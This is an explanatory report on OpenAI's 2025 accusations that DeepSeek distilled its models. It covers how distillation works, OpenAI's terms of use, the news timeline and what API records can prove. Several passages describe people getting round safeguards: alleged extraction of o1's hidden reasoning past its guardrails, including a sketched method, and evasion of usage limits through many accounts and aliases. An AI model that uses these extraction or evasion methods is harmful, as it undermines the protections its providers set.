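# OpenAI's accusations that DeepSeek copied its models, January 2025 to February 2026

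## DeepSeek R1, distillation and OpenAI's terms of use

In January 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it was reviewing signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its AI models on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect such output and had hidden where their requests came from. Training one AI model (the student) on the outputs or judgments of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

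The accusation contains three claims that people often treat as one: that DeepSeek staff used OpenAI's models, that DeepSeek trained its own models on the outputs, and that this explains why its best-known model, R1, was so good and so cheap. Each claim needs separate evidence. DeepSeek's programmers could have used ChatGPT every day, as programmers elsewhere did, without any of its output reaching a training set. Even if some output did, it might not account for much of what R1 could do.

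### The release of R1

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 and financed through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Very few such models existed at the time, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. The best known was OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December.

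R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but not in general knowledge, according to DeepSeek's own figures. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, against 79.2% for o1. V3 had solved only 39.2% of the same problems, about half R1's score. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, R1 was rated 2029 and o1 2061. OpenAI's model kept a lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%), and a larger one on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts (47.0% to 30.1%).

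For this comparison, DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself. It said this was because o1's API (the paid interface through which software sends requests to the model and receives its answers) was hard to reach from mainland China. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek employees had found ways around that obstacle. R1 also matched o1 on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where people vote between two anonymous answers, sharing first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January after the site corrected for differences in style.

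The low reported cost of training DeepSeek's models alarmed investors. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3 at about $5.6 million, which left out earlier research and experiments but was still a small fraction of what most people thought a leading model cost. It also gave R1 away under a licence that let anyone download, change and sell it. Investors had valued shares across the technology industry on the expectation that companies would need to buy ever more chips to improve AI, and on 27 January US technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in market value. Just Security, a law and policy journal, recalled a year later that commentators had widely called the release a "Sputnik moment" for American AI.

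R1's low price made the question of copying urgent. If R1's abilities came from DeepSeek's engineering, American companies had been overspending. But if they came from OpenAI's models, OpenAI had in effect paid for part of R1's development, and the low price was much weaker evidence of what it costs to build such a model from scratch.

### How distillation works

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Large models gave the best results but were too slow and expensive to serve to many users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a small model could learn much of what a large one had learned, and the three Google researchers looked for a more general way to do it.

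Their method relies on the fact that a model which sorts images gives a probability to every possible answer. Shown a handwritten 2, it may give nearly all the probability to "2", one part in a million to "3" and one part in a billion to "7". For a differently shaped 2, the probabilities for "3" and "7" may be reversed. These small probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, information that the label "2" alone doesn't contain.

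To transfer this information, the developer runs the teacher on an example and keeps the whole list of probabilities. At ordinary settings the small ones are too small to influence training, so the developer first flattens the list. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities like this:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", normally 1. Suppose three answers have raw scores of 10, 4 and 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.997, 0.0025 and 0.0001. At $T = 5$ they are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The order is the same, but the difference between the two wrong answers is now large enough to learn from. The developer then trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities as closely as possible at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 after training.

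On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network built by Hinton and colleagues (the teacher) made 67 errors, and a smaller one (the student) made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's flattened probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one setting that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

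A competitor working through an API cannot do exactly this. For a language model, the full list has a number for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. The company that owns the teacher model has those numbers, but a customer normally gets only the text.

A model can learn a good deal from another model's text without access to its probabilities. Kim and Rush, at Harvard, tested this on machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They had a large model (the teacher) translate its training sentences, then trained a small model (the student) on those translations as if human translators had written them. From English to German, this worked better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word, and their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. It worked even though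 each translation was a small sample of what the teacher could have produced. In one language pair, the translation they kept accounted on average for 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Translation is a much narrower task than answering any question a user may type, so the experiment doesn't show how much a chatbot would gain.

The quantity that the developer reduces during this kind of training, the loss, is

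$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the teacher's answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The loss at each position is larger when the student assigns a lower probability to the teacher's token.

For example, a teacher model might answer the question "What is 7 × 8?" with "It is 56", which is three tokens if each word counts as one. If the untrained student gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.21. About 72% of the loss comes from "56", so training changes the student's prediction of that token most. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.84, and the student is more likely to give the teacher's answer. A developer repeats this over many thousands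 of answers. The answers don't include the teacher's full probabilities, which could also have trained the student to treat 54 as a likelier mistake than 12.

The calculation is the same whether $y$ came from a textbook, a paid expert or ChatGPT. The teacher also doesn't have to be available while the student trains. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of the energy use of distillation in translation, classes training on teacher-written text as an "offline" method because the teacher writes everything in advance, whereas matching its probabilities during training means running it repeatedly. OpenAI can see requests arriving at its own servers, but any training on the answers would have taken place later on DeepSeek's machines. Nolan noted in the first days of the dispute that OpenAI would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal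 data.

### Writing, grading and filtering

So far the teacher model has written answers for the student model to imitate, which is the use most people have in mind. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data. Two other uses of a strong model also recur in the accusations against DeepSeek.

A teacher model can grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers to a problem and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. A simple program can score answers to 7 × 8, but other tasks need a capable judge. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language while keeping every feature. Because the student writes its own answers and receives only grades from the teacher, it would probably sound less like the teacher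 than a model trained on the teacher's prose. This could make distillation harder to detect from the way a model writes.

A teacher can also clean data by removing duplicates and junk from a large collection of text, finding subtle errors in worked solutions, or rewriting bad examples. If the teacher only filters the data, it affects which examples stay in the training set but need not add any text of its own. CNAS lists extracting chains of thought as a separate method, but in the arithmetic above it counts as writing, because the teacher's reasoning becomes part of $y$.

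News reports have not always defined distillation the same way. In January 2025, Nolan explained it as training one model on the outputs of another. A year later, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026), a Reuters report on OpenAI's memo to Congress, described a technique in which an older, more powerful model evaluates the answers of a newer one. This description covers only grading and omits what had been the main worry, the wholesale collection of text.

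### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

The most valuable text a reasoning model produces for training a student model is the working before the answer. In the AIME, a math competition, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Training a student only on those numbers teaches it to jump to a result and gives it little help with the next problem. If the training text includes the full working, the student learns every intermediate step through the same loss, such as setting up the equation, trying an approach, noticing an error and going back.

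DeepSeek itself trained smaller models on such text. Along with R1, it released six models made by training existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples from R1's own development. DeepSeek owned R1 and had access to every step of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the six models reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models.

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI said it would show users a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought. It said it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which required leaving it unpolished, and did not want to show unpolished reasoning to users. It also cited "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that API customers paid for the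 hidden steps and never saw them.

This makes it hard to sustain the simplest story about R1, that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning off the screen, but it does not rule out copying by harder routes. Nolan thought the step-by-step character of o1's visible answers could be enough to help train a rival. CNAS reports that carefully built prompts can still get American models to reveal their hidden reasoning. Final answers are also useful without the reasoning, because a developer who trains by reinforcement learning needs problems with reliable answers to check against, and a strong model can supply those.

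### Ordinary practice, and what it does not copy

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to the *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026) of Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Academics distil commercial models in their research, and the field largely accepts this so long as they are not building a commercial rival. CNAS notes that OpenAI itself sells distillation tools so that business customers can make customised versions of its models. OpenAI objects to what it calls adversarial distillation, which means distilling its models without permission in order to build a competing one.

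Words such as "theft" and "copying" also suggest that distillation can take the model itself, which it cannot. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and for today's leading models the file containing them probably runs to several terabytes. Stealing a model means obtaining that file. A developer who collects the model's answers has only text, and must still design a new model, train it broadly on ordinary data and pay for the computing. Toner told the senators that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of this work but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. CNAS, which is far more alarmed about the Chinese companies, agrees that distillation needs no access to the weights. It counts that as part of the danger, because the defences American companies have built around their weights do not stop distillation.

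### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's objection rests on its contract with customers. Its *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November, governed use of its API. Clause 2(e) bars customers from using output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". Customers may still use output to build models that mainly classify or organise data, if they keep those models to themselves, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models within OpenAI's service.

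The clause does not mention distillation, and whether a customer breaches it depends on the customer's purpose rather than the technique. The terms define output as whatever the service returns in response to a customer's input, which on a plain reading includes a grade or a cleaned-up paragraph as well as an essay. A company might argue that an in-house filter trained on grades from OpenAI's models is a permitted classifier. If the company then used the filter to prepare training data for a rival chatbot, OpenAI could reply that the purpose was to build a competing product.

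The same terms give customers ownership of the output they receive. OpenAI's complaint is therefore less that DeepSeek took OpenAI's property than that a customer broke an agreement about how to use output the customer owned, and Toner accordingly calls such use a contractual violation. Whether it is also unlawful in some other way is a separate question. The terms also bind only those who agreed to them, and reading ChatGPT's answers on a public website does not amount to agreeing to OpenAI's business terms.

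OpenAI's 2025 Services Agreement, written after R1 came out, keeps the ban on competing models and its exceptions almost word for word. It also forbids customers from bypassing the service's protective measures or using the service outside the countries OpenAI supports, which do not include China. Under these later terms, any request a DeepSeek employee made to OpenAI's models from Hangzhou would be a breach, whether or not the answers were used to train a model.

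## The January 2025 investigation by OpenAI and Microsoft

The events behind OpenAI's first accusation took place in autumn 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. They became public on 28 January 2025, the day after the fall in technology shares. Over the next two weeks, officials, company spokespeople and anonymous sources made claims about DeepSeek that varied widely in strength, and none of them published evidence.

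### The activity in autumn 2024

Almost everything known about the activity comes from two news reports with anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cited "people familiar with the matter", who said that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn and believed they "may be linked to DeepSeek". Microsoft, OpenAI's technology partner and largest investor, told OpenAI about the activity. The sources said it could breach OpenAI's terms of service, or could mean that the group had tried to get round OpenAI's limits on how much data it could obtain.

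The Financial Times also reported, citing a person "with direct knowledge", that OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation. This account comes from *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), a copy of the newspaper's story published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

The suspects had sent requests to a commercial service and received the answers. Microsoft seems to have been alarmed by how much data they took and who they might be. Bloomberg described the data-taking as "exfiltrating", a word that security researchers normally use for an intruder smuggling data out of a system, but neither report described a break-in.

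Neither report gave the number of accounts or requests, the OpenAI model involved, or the reason for connecting the accounts to DeepSeek. "A large amount" of data is also vague. DeepSeek later trained its six small reasoning models on 800,000 examples, so a collection of that size can be very useful for teaching a particular skill, but it would be a tiny part of the text developers use in the first stage of training a large general model.

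### Sacks on 28 January

Nolan wrote that rumours of distillation had circulated since DeepSeek released V3 in December. On 27 January, Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) had already mentioned "indications" that DeepSeek had used o1's outputs to begin training R1 to reason.

David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's new adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, brought the suspicion to a much larger audience in a Fox News interview on Tuesday 28 January. Asked whether theft of intellectual property might be behind DeepSeek's progress, he replied, "It's possible" (*DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, on the trade site Telecoms.com). He then described distillation and said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models".

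Sacks was therefore cautious about alleging theft, but he presented distillation as something DeepSeek had done. He also came close to saying that distillation explained DeepSeek's success. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) quoted him predicting that American companies would soon take steps to prevent distillation, and that this "would definitely slow down some of these copycat models".

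He didn't describe the evidence. Nolan reported him as saying that OpenAI had it, but in the remarks that news outlets quoted, he didn't say whose it was. He may have known what Microsoft had seen, or he may have been repeating talk in Silicon Valley. In the longer quotation that 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* printed, he described a student model that asks its teacher millions of questions and learns to "mimic the reasoning process". That explanation fitted o1 badly, because OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users.

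Bloomberg published the first version of its story on the same Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Bloomberg updated the story on 29 January.

### OpenAI's statements on 29 January

OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks. It told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected DeepSeek had carried out, but declined to give details. In a statement to several news organisations, it said that companies based in China, and others, were "constantly trying" to distil leading American models. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that this statement did not name DeepSeek.

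In a second statement, OpenAI said it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share information as it learned more. Bloomberg presented this as a response to Sacks. Nolan's story, timestamped 10:26 that morning in New York, included only the general statement. Bloomberg's update about two hours later included the one naming DeepSeek. The times suggest that OpenAI named DeepSeek in a prepared statement only after Sacks had accused the company on television. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Took All of its Data Without Consent* (2025) repeated the statement from the New York Times, which attributed it to a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois.

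Sacks called the evidence "substantial", while OpenAI spoke of "indications" and of what DeepSeek "may have" done. OpenAI had access to its own account records and, as far as anyone knows, Sacks did not. Company lawyers tend to prefer cautious language, so OpenAI's wording doesn't prove that the records were weak. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to encourage doubt about R1, which had made the company's spending look excessive, and it still did not say that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models or that distillation explained R1's quality or price.

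OpenAI partly confirmed one point in the anonymous reports. It told Nolan that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts to distil its models and had revoked access for the accounts involved. It did not say on the record that any of those accounts belonged to DeepSeek.

Others made much stronger claims than OpenAI or Sacks. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing on 29 January, "They stole things, they broke in". He added that they had taken American intellectual property, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nobody had reported a break-in. PetaPixel's headline was also wrong, because OpenAI never claimed to have lost "all of its data".

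DeepSeek did not answer reporters' questions. They arrived at the start of the Lunar New Year holiday, which may explain the first few days of silence.

### What API records can establish

A company that sells access to a model through an API has to record usage to bill its customers. Each request carries a key tied to an account, which usually has an email address and a means of payment. The company can also see when each request arrived, which IP address it came from and which model it was for. If it stores the text, it also has the questions and answers.

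Volume is the simplest thing to measure, but it may not be very informative on its own. Suppose OpenAI allowed an account to send 500 requests a minute. A single account could then collect 800,000 answers in about 27 hours, and a busy company with an ordinary product might send just as many requests. With 20 accounts, it would take 80 minutes. Bloomberg's sources thought the group might have been getting around limits on use, and spreading requests across accounts is one way to do that.

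Investigators can learn more about the purpose of requests from their pattern. A customer-service chatbot passes on questions worded in many different ways, mostly while customers are awake. Someone building a training set might instead send thousands of mathematics problems without repeating any, and ask for full working in the same words each time. Several accounts that send different parts of one list of problems and are paid for with the same card probably have one operator.

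Connecting that operator to a particular company is harder. OpenAI did not offer its service in China, so a DeepSeek employee would have needed a foreign connection or an intermediary, either of which could hide the employer's name. A DeepSeek email address or company card would be strong evidence, but an internet address in Hangzhou would be much weaker, since many other technology companies operate there. The phrase "believe may be linked" suggests that Microsoft's researchers had not directly identified the operator when they saw the activity, though OpenAI could have learned more later.

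Even a firm identification would not establish the users' purpose. A developer might send thousands of problems to a rival's model simply to compare its answers with those of the developer's own model. DeepSeek's paper relied on OpenAI's own scores for o1, but anyone at DeepSeek with API access might still have used it for private tests.

The records would also look the same whether DeepSeek had trained a model on the answers, used them to check its own data or thrown them away. Lutz Finger, a technology investor and Cornell lecturer, told AP that DeepSeek had probably used distillation but that this would be hard to prove because the practice is easy to disguise.

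API records can therefore strongly support the claim that DeepSeek staff used OpenAI's models and make it likely that they were collecting training data, but they cannot show that the data went into V3 or R1. This limitation matters less to a company deciding whether to close an account. In the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that AI companies often cut off customers whose pattern of use suggests distillation. OpenAI could reasonably have blocked the accounts on evidence too weak for a public accusation.

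DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, which would have shown whether the company had copied OpenAI's models. Outsiders could only look for traces of those models in the way DeepSeek's models answered.

### Which model the data could have served

Bloomberg's sources gave only one date, "the fall", which in American usage runs from September to December. OpenAI and DeepSeek each released reasoning models during those months.

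| Date | Release | Relation to data collected in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Could have supplied answers for most of the autumn |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-lite-preview | Could have used only what the group collected early |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | Could have supplied answers only at the end of the autumn |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek's V3 | Could have used the data, most easily late in training |
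| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Could have used all of it |

V3 was a general chat model, so DeepSeek would not have needed o1 to help train it. OpenAI pays people to write and rate answers so that its models reply helpfully. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral candidate in AI at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it is very common for start-ups and academics to train on the outputs of models like ChatGPT, because they then "get this human feedback step for free". Developers usually do this training after a model has learned from general text, so answers collected from OpenAI's ordinary chat models in the autumn could have been ready in time for V3.

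R1-lite-preview, a smaller forerunner of R1, makes it less likely that DeepSeek simply imitated OpenAI's model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article, dates its release to November, about two months after o1-preview appeared. *Reasoning Revealed*, from the same newsletter, gives its score on the AIME mathematics competition as 52.5%, against 44.6% for o1-preview. Two months is enough time to collect o1-preview's answers and train on them, but a model trained only to imitate another would not normally beat it by eight points. DeepSeek must have used another method, such as reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, though some of o1-preview's answers could still have helped it get started.

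R1 came out late enough that it could have used any OpenAI output collected in the autumn. It was also built on V3, so any OpenAI output used to train V3 would have influenced R1 even if DeepSeek never collected answers from a reasoning model. The full version of o1, which people most often compared with R1, is the least likely to have been involved in the activity Microsoft saw, since it wasn't available until December.

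Given these dates, the data could have been used to train V3, R1 or both. Knowing which OpenAI model the accounts had used would narrow this down considerably, but neither Bloomberg nor the Financial Times reported it.

### Microsoft sells access to R1

Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on the same Wednesday that OpenAI named DeepSeek. Its announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025), is timestamped noon Pacific time on 29 January, less than three hours after Bloomberg's updated story. Microsoft said R1 had been through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" and was joining a catalogue of more than 1,800 models. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Microsoft also said it planned to let customers run smaller versions of R1 on their own PCs, but it did not mention the investigation.

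BGR's *Microsoft just added DeepSeek R1 to Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) called the move surprisingly sudden given OpenAI's claim. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, but its cloud business had a different interest, because it rented out computers to customers who wanted to run whatever model was popular. R1's licence let anyone host it, so a rival cloud company could have offered it if Microsoft had refused.

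The suspicions of Microsoft's researchers did not stop the company from selling access to R1, though that decision is little evidence of whether they were right. Fitzmaurice noted in *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had called DeepSeek's models very impressive.

### OpenAI decides not to sue

OpenAI next commented publicly on 30 January, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told NPR that the company was still reviewing the matter "to understand totally what may or may not have occurred" (GBH, 2025). He called DeepSeek's product "pretty impressive" and said he expected to learn much more over the next couple of weeks.

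On 3 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Tokyo that "we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now". Agence France-Presse's *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek* also quoted him as saying that OpenAI would go on building good products and was "happy to have another competitor". A week later Lehane told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI had seen "some evidence", the same phrase the company had given the Financial Times, and was continuing its review. The only new fact in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Spoken to Government Officials About DeepSeek Probe* (2025) was that OpenAI had discussed the matter with government officials, though Lehane would not elaborate.

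Altman gave no legal reason for not suing DeepSeek, but a lawsuit would have been difficult. In *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, the law firm Winston & Strawn thought that claims under copyright, patent or trade secret law did not look promising. OpenAI was unlikely to have patents covering its models' outputs alone, and it had offered no specific evidence that DeepSeek had illegally accessed secret data.

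Sokhansanj came to a similar view of distillation in general. A model's ordinary answers are hard to claim as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. American law against computer intrusion does not usually cover a breach of a website's terms alone, but it could apply if a company that had lost access used false accounts or other people's credentials to get back in. How DeepSeek obtained OpenAI's answers might therefore matter more in court than what it did with them. In January 2025 OpenAI had not publicly accused DeepSeek of evading a block, though it later made a more specific allegation about DeepSeek employees.

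### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people found it hard to sympathise with OpenAI, which had trained its own models on huge amounts of other people's writing without permission. The New York Times and a number of authors were suing it for copyright infringement. 404 Media opened its response to the accusation with a long line of written laughter, and called it "incredibly ironic" that a company which had gathered data from all of humanity, largely without authorisation, should complain when somebody did the same to it. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the same comparison in a Los Angeles Times column, *OpenAI accuses China of stealing its content* (Hiltzik, 2025).

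OpenAI's defence in the copyright cases was fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. Hiltzik thought the complaint against DeepSeek fell into "a somewhat different category" because it concerned a customer's breach of OpenAI's terms. On this view, OpenAI can consistently say that copyright law allows a company to learn from published text and that a customer who promises not to build a rival with its output should keep the promise. When Hiltzik asked OpenAI whether it was accusing DeepSeek of what OpenAI itself had been accused of, the company did not respond.

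Finger answered the argument from contract by telling AP that training ChatGPT on articles from Forbes or the New York Times had also broken those publishers' terms of service. If so, OpenAI had ignored the same sort of rule that it now wanted DeepSeek to follow. The two cases may still differ, because a customer who opens an account accepts its conditions, while a company that uses a program to collect pages from a public website may never have agreed to any. This distinction helps OpenAI only if it collected the text without accepting such conditions and DeepSeek's staff were the account holders.

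Lehane answered differently when NPR's Mary Louise Kelly asked him the question. He described one library visitor who borrows a book, learns from it and returns it, and another who keeps the book and publishes it under his own name. His point was that developers who build on OpenAI's technology with its permission are like the first visitor, and a company that replicates its models is like the second.

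Lehane's library comparison doesn't work very well, and the contract gave him a better argument. Distillation does not take the teacher model away from its owner, so it is closer to reading a book than to keeping it. If learning from text is innocent when OpenAI does it, DeepSeek could say the same about learning from ChatGPT's answers. Lehane also did not address Kelly's objection that OpenAI had used other people's work without permission.

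Winston & Strawn observed that OpenAI's reliance on fair use would make it harder for the company to argue in court that DeepSeek's similar practices were theft. These criticisms do not bear on whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, and several of the critics assumed that it had. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, accepted in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* that people and companies had good reason to worry about others taking their data to build AI models, but objected to hearing the complaint from OpenAI.

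## What OpenAI told the White House and Congress in spring 2025

In January OpenAI had promised to share information about DeepSeek as it learned more. By mid-April it had written about the company to both Congress and the White House. OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of specific acts in its letter to Congress, but did not mention distillation in its much longer public submission to the White House.

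### The submission to the White House

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent 15 pages of proposals to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over users' data on demand. He also wrote that its models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property. He gave no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek, which Liang had financed through his own hedge fund. However, few Chinese companies could refuse a direct order from the party.

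OpenAI wanted the US government to sort countries into three tiers. Countries in the top tier would have the easiest access to American AI technology. In return, the government could require them to ban Chinese equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, "such as the risk of IP theft". China would be in the bottom tier, with no access to what OpenAI called democratic AI systems. OpenAI already kept its service out of China, so the proposal would in effect have made a company rule government policy.

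The passage that comes closest to distillation concerns China's theft of American technology. Lehane gave as examples the theft of model weights and chip designs, and unauthorised access to data centres. He did not include distillation, although OpenAI had told reporters only six weeks earlier that it was reviewing signs of it.

OpenAI did not explain the omission, but the complaint would have been awkward to make alongside another request in the same document. Lehane asked the government to protect American companies' right to train on copyrighted work, arguing that OpenAI's models "learn from the works and extract patterns" instead of reproducing them. DeepSeek could have made much the same argument for training on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI may also have preferred to discuss its investigation in private letters, since the submission was meant for publication.

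Lehane wrote that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" and that its release mattered as a gauge of the competition with China, because it showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. This is an odd way to describe a model one believes to be mainly a copy, although a competitor who can copy quickly also narrows the lead. OpenAI could have told the White House that its own models explained R1's quality, but it did not.

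### Four sentences from OpenAI's letter

On 16 April the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan panel that investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Most of it covers matters other than distillation, including user data sent to China and DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips that American export controls may have covered. The section on distillation is about a page long and quotes a single paragraph from a letter OpenAI had written to the committee.

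A footnote gives the source as "Document on file with the Select Committee". The committee published only four sentences of the letter, without its date or any evidence that came with it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rest of the letter strengthened or qualified those sentences.

OpenAI began by saying its review had found that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". This was a firmer and more specific accusation than in January, when the company had spoken of indications that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. Distillation trains a student model to imitate text written by a teacher model, and reasoning was the text OpenAI had tried hardest to keep from competitors.

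It is unclear how much reasoning the employees obtained. The phrase "guardrails in OpenAI's models" suggests the training and filters that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning, rather than account limits. A user might get round them by, for instance, asking the model to copy its hidden reasoning into the final answer. If DeepSeek's employees collected o1's raw chains of thought this way, they had overcome the main obstacle to copying its reasoning. But "reasoning outputs" could also mean the summaries that OpenAI showed to users, or ordinary answers with some steps written out. The quoted paragraph contains no dates or quantities and does not identify the OpenAI model.

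OpenAI wrote that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, but it did not say that DeepSeek had trained a model on them. OpenAI's account records could not have shown that such training took place.

To connect the outputs to R1, OpenAI reported observing "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" in R1 like those of its own models. This was a new kind of evidence, and it also points to R1 being trained to imitate another model's text, not only on grades for its own answers. OpenAI could compare R1's visible reasoning with o1's hidden reasoning. Outsiders could not repeat this comparison on any scale because they lacked access to o1's reasoning, though some compared the models' ordinary writing.

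OpenAI reported "instances" of similarity but gave no examples or counts, so the observation is hard to weigh. Some resemblance would be likely even if DeepSeek had never used OpenAI's models, since by 2025 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT. Two models trained to solve mathematics problems may also develop the same behaviors independently, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

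OpenAI next wrote that DeepSeek employees had used its models "to grade model responses and filter and transform training data". Neither use had come up in the January dispute, which was only about collecting text. "Transform" probably means rewriting examples, in which case some text written by OpenAI's models would have ended up in the training data.

API records could support this allegation better than any of the others. A request to grade an answer contains the question, the answer and instructions for scoring it, so an investigator who reads a few thousand such requests can see what kind of work the customer is doing. It would still be unclear what the customer did with the grades, because developers often use a strong model as a judge only to measure their own model's performance, and those requests look much the same. Filtering requests are stronger evidence of training, because people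 seldom clean training data unless they intend to train a model.

The paragraph ended with the claim that DeepSeek had "likely also used leading open-source AI models to create high-quality synthetic data". This would also mean training on text written by another model, but not one of OpenAI's. OpenAI gave no basis for the claim, and probably couldn't have found one in its own records, because anyone can run an open model on their own computers. OpenAI had not said this publicly in January. The claim does little to help its case, because if DeepSeek also learned from other models, less of R1's ability came from OpenAI's.

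The committee also reported OpenAI's remark that DeepSeek, not an American laboratory, was the first company to release a model "replicating" OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, the family that began with o1. DeepSeek could have done this quickly without copying, by working out its own way to build such a model. Its early lead over o1-preview in mathematics suggests that it did at least some of that work itself.

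### The committee's own allegations

The committee added several claims that do not appear in the quoted part of OpenAI's letter. It wrote that DeepSeek personnel had "infiltrated" American AI models under aliases and had bought "dozens of accounts" through "a sophisticated network of international banking channels" to hide who they were. It gave no footnote for these claims. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* attributed them to industry leaders who had met the committee. The claims concern American models in general, so some of the accounts may have been with companies other than OpenAI.

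The claims about aliases and banking, if true, are good evidence that DeepSeek staff used American models but weak evidence that they trained on the outputs. False names and foreign payment methods would suggest that the buyers knew OpenAI didn't want them as customers. But OpenAI excluded China, so a programmer in Hangzhou who wanted ChatGPT's help with ordinary code would also have needed to get around the restriction. Dozens of accounts could belong to one organised collection effort or to dozens of employees trying the models out of curiosity.

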